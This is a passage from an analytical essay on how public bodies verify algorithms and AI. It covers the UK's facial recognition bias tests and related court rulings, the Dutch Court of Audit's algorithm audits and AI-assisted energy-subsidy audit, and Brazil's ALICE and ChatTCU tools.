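At 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found only 91.9 percent of the people who were in the database, down from 99.0 percent at 0.80.

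The harm falls on people with custody photographs, who may become suspects because they resemble someone else. The laboratory pointed out that the mix of people the police search for can affect who is wrongly listed more than the software's bias does. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top-ranked false matches. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, the figure would be 9 percent, still far above Black women's share of arrests, which is about 1 percent in the laboratory's calculation.

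### The government's response

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the ministry had bought a new algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups, and planned to try it in police work early in 2026. It had asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, and the police had reissued their guidance to users. The ministry stressed that a trained operator and an investigator review every possible match. Such review may well prevent some wrongful investigations, but the judges in Bridges had held that human review does not satisfy the equality duty.

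The ministry did not give the threshold that police use, but it said that at their setting the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's figures, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The police had tried a stricter setting. Forces successfully lobbied against it because it produced fewer potential suspects, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned possible matches had fallen from 56 to 14 percent, according to Briefly's summary of their article. That drop does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 kept most true matches, but the test photographs were generally good. A strict threshold may lose more true matches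 when the picture is a blurred CCTV frame.

Police had known of the bias for more than a year, according to Liberty (2025), the civil liberties group that supported Bridges. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only about a week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The test did not rely on the vendor's evidence, but the Home Office, which provides the database, commissioned it and published the results. Regulators would be better placed if they received such results directly from the laboratory.

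The laboratory has also used the Met's images to test software from Idemia, for a new national matching service (National Physical Laboratory, 2025), and from Corsight, for live use (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the images makes it easier to compare vendors, but any gaps in them affect every test. A vendor that obtained the images could also train its software to pass the tests.

### Later British law

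The High Court rejected a second major challenge to live facial recognition in April 2026, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Thompson is a community worker whom police detained in 2024 after the system misidentified him, and Carlo is the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The judges disagreed and found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026).

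The judges also said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The case was decided on human rights grounds rather than the equality duty, so it leaves the equality duty ruling in Bridges intact. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

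The government wants clearer legislation. The Home Office's *Options assessment* called the existing oversight a "patchwork" that is hard to understand. After a public consultation, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The rules would form part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. The commissioner who oversees biometrics supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The watchdog could do more to enforce verification if it could commission its own tests, see the thresholds in use and publish the results without the Home Office's permission.

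### Would a second product from the same vendor be enough?

If a force checked NeoFace only with another AI product from NEC, the check would probably not satisfy the Bridges duty, though neither ruling covers this case and the law is not settled. NEC would be vouching for its own system, much as it did through Roberts's statement. That would hardly count as "independent verification", even if the second product had a different name and interface.

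The two products might also make the same mistakes. At the rate measured for Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in a database would produce 99 false matches. If a second product trained on the same faces repeated 80 of those matches, the force would see only 19 disagreements. It might conclude that the false-match rate was about 2 percent, when it was about 10 percent.

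The National Physical Laboratory has shown that a better test is practical. That makes it harder for a police force to argue that it verified the software "directly", because its own staff ran the comparison, and that the law asks only for reasonable steps. The argument might have had some merit in 2017. A product from another vendor would be a more independent check, though it might share some of NeoFace's errors. The force could instead run NeoFace on photographs of people whose identities it knows and count the false matches in each group, without needing a second product.

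## The Dutch and Brazilian audit courts

The Netherlands Court of Audit holds Dutch ministries to much the same principle that English judges applied to South Wales Police. One system it examined was an algorithm meant to help road inspectors. An outside partner had built it, and the department in charge could not monitor how well it performed. Three of the court's staff, Gün, Turksema and van Noordt, write in the ECA Journal (2026), a magazine of the European Court of Auditors, that a public body remains just as responsible for checking an algorithm when a partner builds it. (The road inspectors hardly used this one anyway, because they said they already knew what to do.)

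The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is an audit office, not a court of law. It has examined central government since 1814, has 313 staff and belongs to neither the government nor parliament, according to its annual report, *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* (2026). It chooses its own subjects and has a legal right to see the records of every part of central government, but it cannot force ministers to act. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) does similar work for Congress. It has stronger powers, since it can fine officials and order an agency to suspend a purchase. Both institutions examine government technology and use AI in their own work.

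### The childcare benefits scandal

Algorithms became a political issue in the Netherlands because of a scandal over childcare benefits. For years the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, often tens of thousands of euros per family. It used a risk-scoring model to pick applications for closer inspection, and the model counted lack of Dutch nationality as a risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The public register of government algorithms was a response to the scandal (DutchNews, 2024).

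Officials used the model to select whom to inspect, then demanded full repayment over small mistakes. The model did not determine whether anyone had committed fraud, but officials were much less likely to inspect a family it had not selected.

### Nine algorithms and 433 AI systems

In 2021 the Dutch Court of Audit wrote a framework for auditing algorithms, which its staff describe in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The framework sets requirements for governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT controls. It applies to simple programs that follow written rules as well as to machine learning.

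A year later the auditors used it on nine selected algorithms that the government was running. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had faults that included too little control over how an algorithm performed, a risk of biased results, and weak protection against data leaks or unauthorised access. This sample can't give a failure rate for the whole government, but it shows that the requirements are achievable. Gün and colleagues add that algorithms tend to have more flaws when their developers work apart from the people who do the public task. Since 2023 the court has examined algorithms every year as part of its financial audits.

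For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they were using or had used. They listed 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. It was often unclear whether a system had performed as well as its owners expected.

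Only 5 percent of the 433 systems that organisations reported to the auditors, or about 22, appeared in the public register. The auditors' count depends on what each organisation knew and chose to report, a weakness that New York State's auditors also found in New York City's list of AI tools.

The court also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because the EU's AI Act imposes more duties on riskier ones. Most classified their systems as minimal-risk, and similar systems were classified differently. Some of this reflects honest confusion over a new law. Either way, an auditor who used these classifications to decide what to examine would let the audited agencies influence the choice.

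### The auditors' own American cloud

In January 2025 the court published an audit of the government's use of cloud services. Ministries had not done the required risk assessment for about two thirds of the most important services they ran in public clouds, data centres that a vendor shares among many customers. Barbara Kathmann, an MP who took up the findings, says in an interview in the court's annual report that ministries used to buy cloud services like a box of pens. She thinks attitudes have changed a great deal. But the official policy had not changed when she spoke, and the tax administration was again about to use a foreign provider.

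The auditors also depended on American cloud services. In the foreword to the annual report, the court's president, Pieter Duisenberg, writes that the office had to revise its own IT policy in 2025 for this reason. The court still published a critical audit, which is some evidence that it was independent in practice. But one decision in Washington could disrupt both the ministries and their auditor, as American sanctions had already disrupted the work of the International Criminal Court. International audit standards try to keep an auditor's resources out of its own government's control, which is a different problem from disruption by a foreign government. A publicly built model such as GPT-NL would help only if the auditors could also run it outside American clouds.

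### How the energy-saving audit worked

In January 2026 the court published an audit in which AI did a large part of the analysis. Dutch law requires about 107,500 businesses and institutions that use a lot of energy to take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also encourages energy saving through at least 17 schemes, such as grants and tax deductions, which were worth at least €1.2 billion in 2024. The auditors wanted to know how much of this money paid for measures the recipients already had to take (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?*, 2026).

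The auditors began by interviewing the ministries and agencies that run the schemes. Eleven of the 17 schemes had rules that at least partly prevented overlap with the legal obligation. Eight schemes, including some of those eleven, overlapped with it or might have done. The overlap was certain for four of the eight, and the auditors estimated its size for each year from 2019 to 2024. The records for the other four were too poor to show whether they overlapped.

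The auditors made their estimate in two steps. First, they compared the measures each scheme paid for with the official list of mandatory measures, using the 2019 list for payments up to June 2023 and the 2023 list for later ones. The total awarded for measures on the list was their upper estimate.

Second, the auditors tried to find out which recipients were under the obligation. The climate minister had no complete list, but businesses under the obligation must report which measures they have taken. The auditors took company registration numbers and addresses from the reports filed in 2019 and 2023 and looked for matches among the recipients. They needed the addresses because the obligation applies to each site separately. The lower estimate was the money that went to the matching sites.

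| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper estimate: support for measures on the mandatory list | €5.2 million | €51.4 million |
| Lower estimate: the part that went to sites known to be under the obligation | €0.7 million | €9.5 million |
| Businesses that had filed the required report | 70% | 44% |

The gap between the estimates comes mostly from missing records. In 2023 more than half of the businesses had not filed a report, so the auditors could not tell that the obligation applied to them. The lower estimate may therefore be too low, but it may also be too high, because inspectors can exempt a business from a measure that is not feasible for it, and the minister did not know which businesses had exemptions. One scheme pays sports clubs for insulation, which is mandatory for cavity walls but not for floors. The records did not show which kind a club had installed, so the auditors counted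 all of it in the upper estimate.

### What the AI did

The audit team explained its use of AI some months later, in the journal of the international organisation of audit offices. In *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap*, Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026) write that they "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map the overlap. This suggests that AI helped with the first step, deciding whether a technology in a scheme's paperwork is the same as an item on the mandatory list. Different ministries describe the same pump or lamp in different words, and language models are good at matching such descriptions.

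The audit's own method annex does not mention AI. It explains the calculation clearly and openly describes the gaps in the data, but it does not name a model or vendor, give an error rate for the matches, or identify which matches people redid. A member of parliament who read only the audit would not learn that AI had helped produce the figures.

An error rate would matter here because the upper estimate depends on how accurate the matching was. The annex gives two reasons why the figure may be too high and none why it may be too low. Yet whoever did the matching, a person or a model, could have overlooked a subsidised measure that was on the list. If the matching missed a tenth of the true total by value, the "maximum" of €51.4 million for 2023 was too low and should have been about €57 million.

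The audited ministries are unlikely to catch that kind of error, because they have much less reason to point out a wasted grant that the auditors missed than to dispute one they think was counted wrongly. The ministries saw a draft in October 2025, and the climate minister replied for the government a month later. She accepted the recommendations and stressed that the overlap was small compared with total spending.

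Parliament had the opposite incentive. The day after publication, three MPs sent the minister questions in which they put the overlap at more than €50 million, the top of a range that started at €9.5 million (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Van Oosterhout (GroenLinks-PvdA), Klos (D66) en Teunissen (PvdD)*, 2026).

The court also did not test whether the schemes with preventive rules had paid for mandatory measures anyway, because checking thousands of recipients would have been extremely labour-intensive. AI could make such a check feasible, and I think this is a better reason to use it than doing the same audit faster.

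### ALICE and ChatTCU in Brazil

TCU's best-known tool, ALICE, works at a much earlier stage. It collects the notices that Brazilian federal agencies publish when they want to buy something, searches them for signs of trouble, such as conditions that shut out competitors, and emails alerts to auditors. An auditor then decides whether to look further. TCU can therefore suspend a purchase before the agency signs the contract, whereas an ordinary audit usually happens after the agency has spent the money.

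The Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which audits the executive from inside, created ALICE, and TCU adopted it later. Cooperation between internal and external auditors is normal, and the Dutch court relies heavily on the government's internal audit service in its financial audits. But two offices that search with the same rules will overlook the same rigged tenders, even if they use different vendors and base models. It is unclear how far the two offices' versions of ALICE have diverged since.

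ALICE, however, began largely as a search for suspicious phrases, combined with checks against government databases. People can read rules like these, or like those in Spain's BOSCO software, and add one when they learn of a new trick. Both are harder with a model that has learned its warning signs from past cases.

ChatTCU is a chat assistant that TCU introduced for its staff in 2023. It was built on OpenAI's models, which the court used through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff can ask it to summarise documents, search the court's earlier decisions or answer questions about a case file. The court has two main safeguards. To protect confidentiality, it runs the assistant in its own protected cloud environment, where OpenAI does not train its models on the court's material. To protect accuracy, it makes the person who uses an answer responsible for checking it, but like the Veterans Affairs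 inspectors' check of their summaries, this may miss omissions. OpenAI has also replaced its models several times since 2023, so a test of the original assistant would be a poor guide to the current one.

Many of the agencies that TCU audits are also Microsoft customers. In 2018 the court audited how Microsoft and other large software companies sold licences to federal bodies. As with GAO and the IRS, sharing a vendor does not establish that the auditor and the agencies use the same model. TCU can find out by asking agencies which models their systems use when it audits their technology contracts.

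### Choosing cases and supporting findings

ALICE helps to choose what auditors will examine, while in the Dutch energy audit the subject was already settled and the AI helped to support a finding. The same error rate can do very different amounts of damage in these two roles.

Suppose ALICE scans 10,000 notices, of which 200 have a serious fault. It flags 300, and auditors find that 150 of those are faulty. The other 50 faulty tenders are among the 9,700 notices that nobody opened, so the auditors cannot tell that they exist. No working paper mentions these tenders, no agency responds to a draft about them, and the purchases go ahead. If the auditors read unflagged notices at random, they would need to read about 194 on average to find one faulty tender, and nearly 2,000 to find ten.

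A finding gets more scrutiny because it appears in a report with a number that ministers, MPs and journalists have reasons to dispute. The auditors also keep the records behind the number. In the energy audit, another team could redo the matching from the same payments and lists of mandatory measures, without looking at the AI's answers, and compare the totals.

The distinction is not clear-cut, because every subsidised measure that the AI failed to match was in effect a case it did not select. But that search was limited to the records of the four schemes, so a reviewer would know where to look. ChatTCU could fall into either category, depending on how an auditor uses it. An auditor who asks it to summarise a contract for a finding can reread the contract, but one who asks which of 80 contracts look worth reading may never open the 70 it leaves out.

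Audit offices seem especially keen to use AI to select what to audit. In a survey reported in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*, 87 percent of the national audit offices that responded saw clear advantages in using it to assess risks, which is how auditors usually decide where to look. Gün and colleagues hope that algorithms will spot anomalies so that auditors can concentrate on high-risk areas. No office can read everything, and auditors who choose by instinct also miss cases without knowing it, so even an imperfect tool could improve on their choices. But an office has to measure what both the tool and the auditors miss before it can say that the tool is better.

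Brazil could gather evidence on what ALICE misses at little expense. Companies that think a tender is unfair can complain to TCU, and those that lost the business have a strong motive to do so. The court could count how many of the complaints it upheld concerned tenders that ALICE had read without raising an alert. This would leave out cases in which all the bidders were colluding, since none of them would complain, but it would give the auditors a list of real misses found without the software.

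### Measures of accuracy and of speed

The CGU has publicised figures for the value of purchases that agencies suspended or cancelled after alerts from ALICE. These figures are evidence that some alerts were useful, but they leave out the tenders that ALICE missed. One huge cancelled contract can also make the total large even if hundreds of other alerts were false alarms, and an agency may have had other reasons to cancel.

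Other figures about AI in audit offices measure opinion or adoption. In the same international survey, 92 percent of the offices believed that AI can improve audit results, though most respondents had not yet tried it. Alvar Nõuakas of Estonia's National Audit Office reports in the ECA Journal that in a separate survey of European audit offices, only 20 percent had built AI into their audit work, while more than half had plans but had not started. Gün and colleagues expect automation to speed up audits and reduce human error. An office can easily measure speed by comparing the hours that two similar audits took, but it can measure errors only if it knows the right answers.

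The Dutch range of €9.5 million to €51.4 million mainly reflects the government's poor records rather than errors by the AI, so most of it would remain even with a perfect model. The most useful evidence of the AI's accuracy would come from having energy specialists classify several hundred subsidised measures, including many that the AI did not match, without seeing its answers. If an audit office published the results in its method annex, other auditors could judge the tool as well as the finding.
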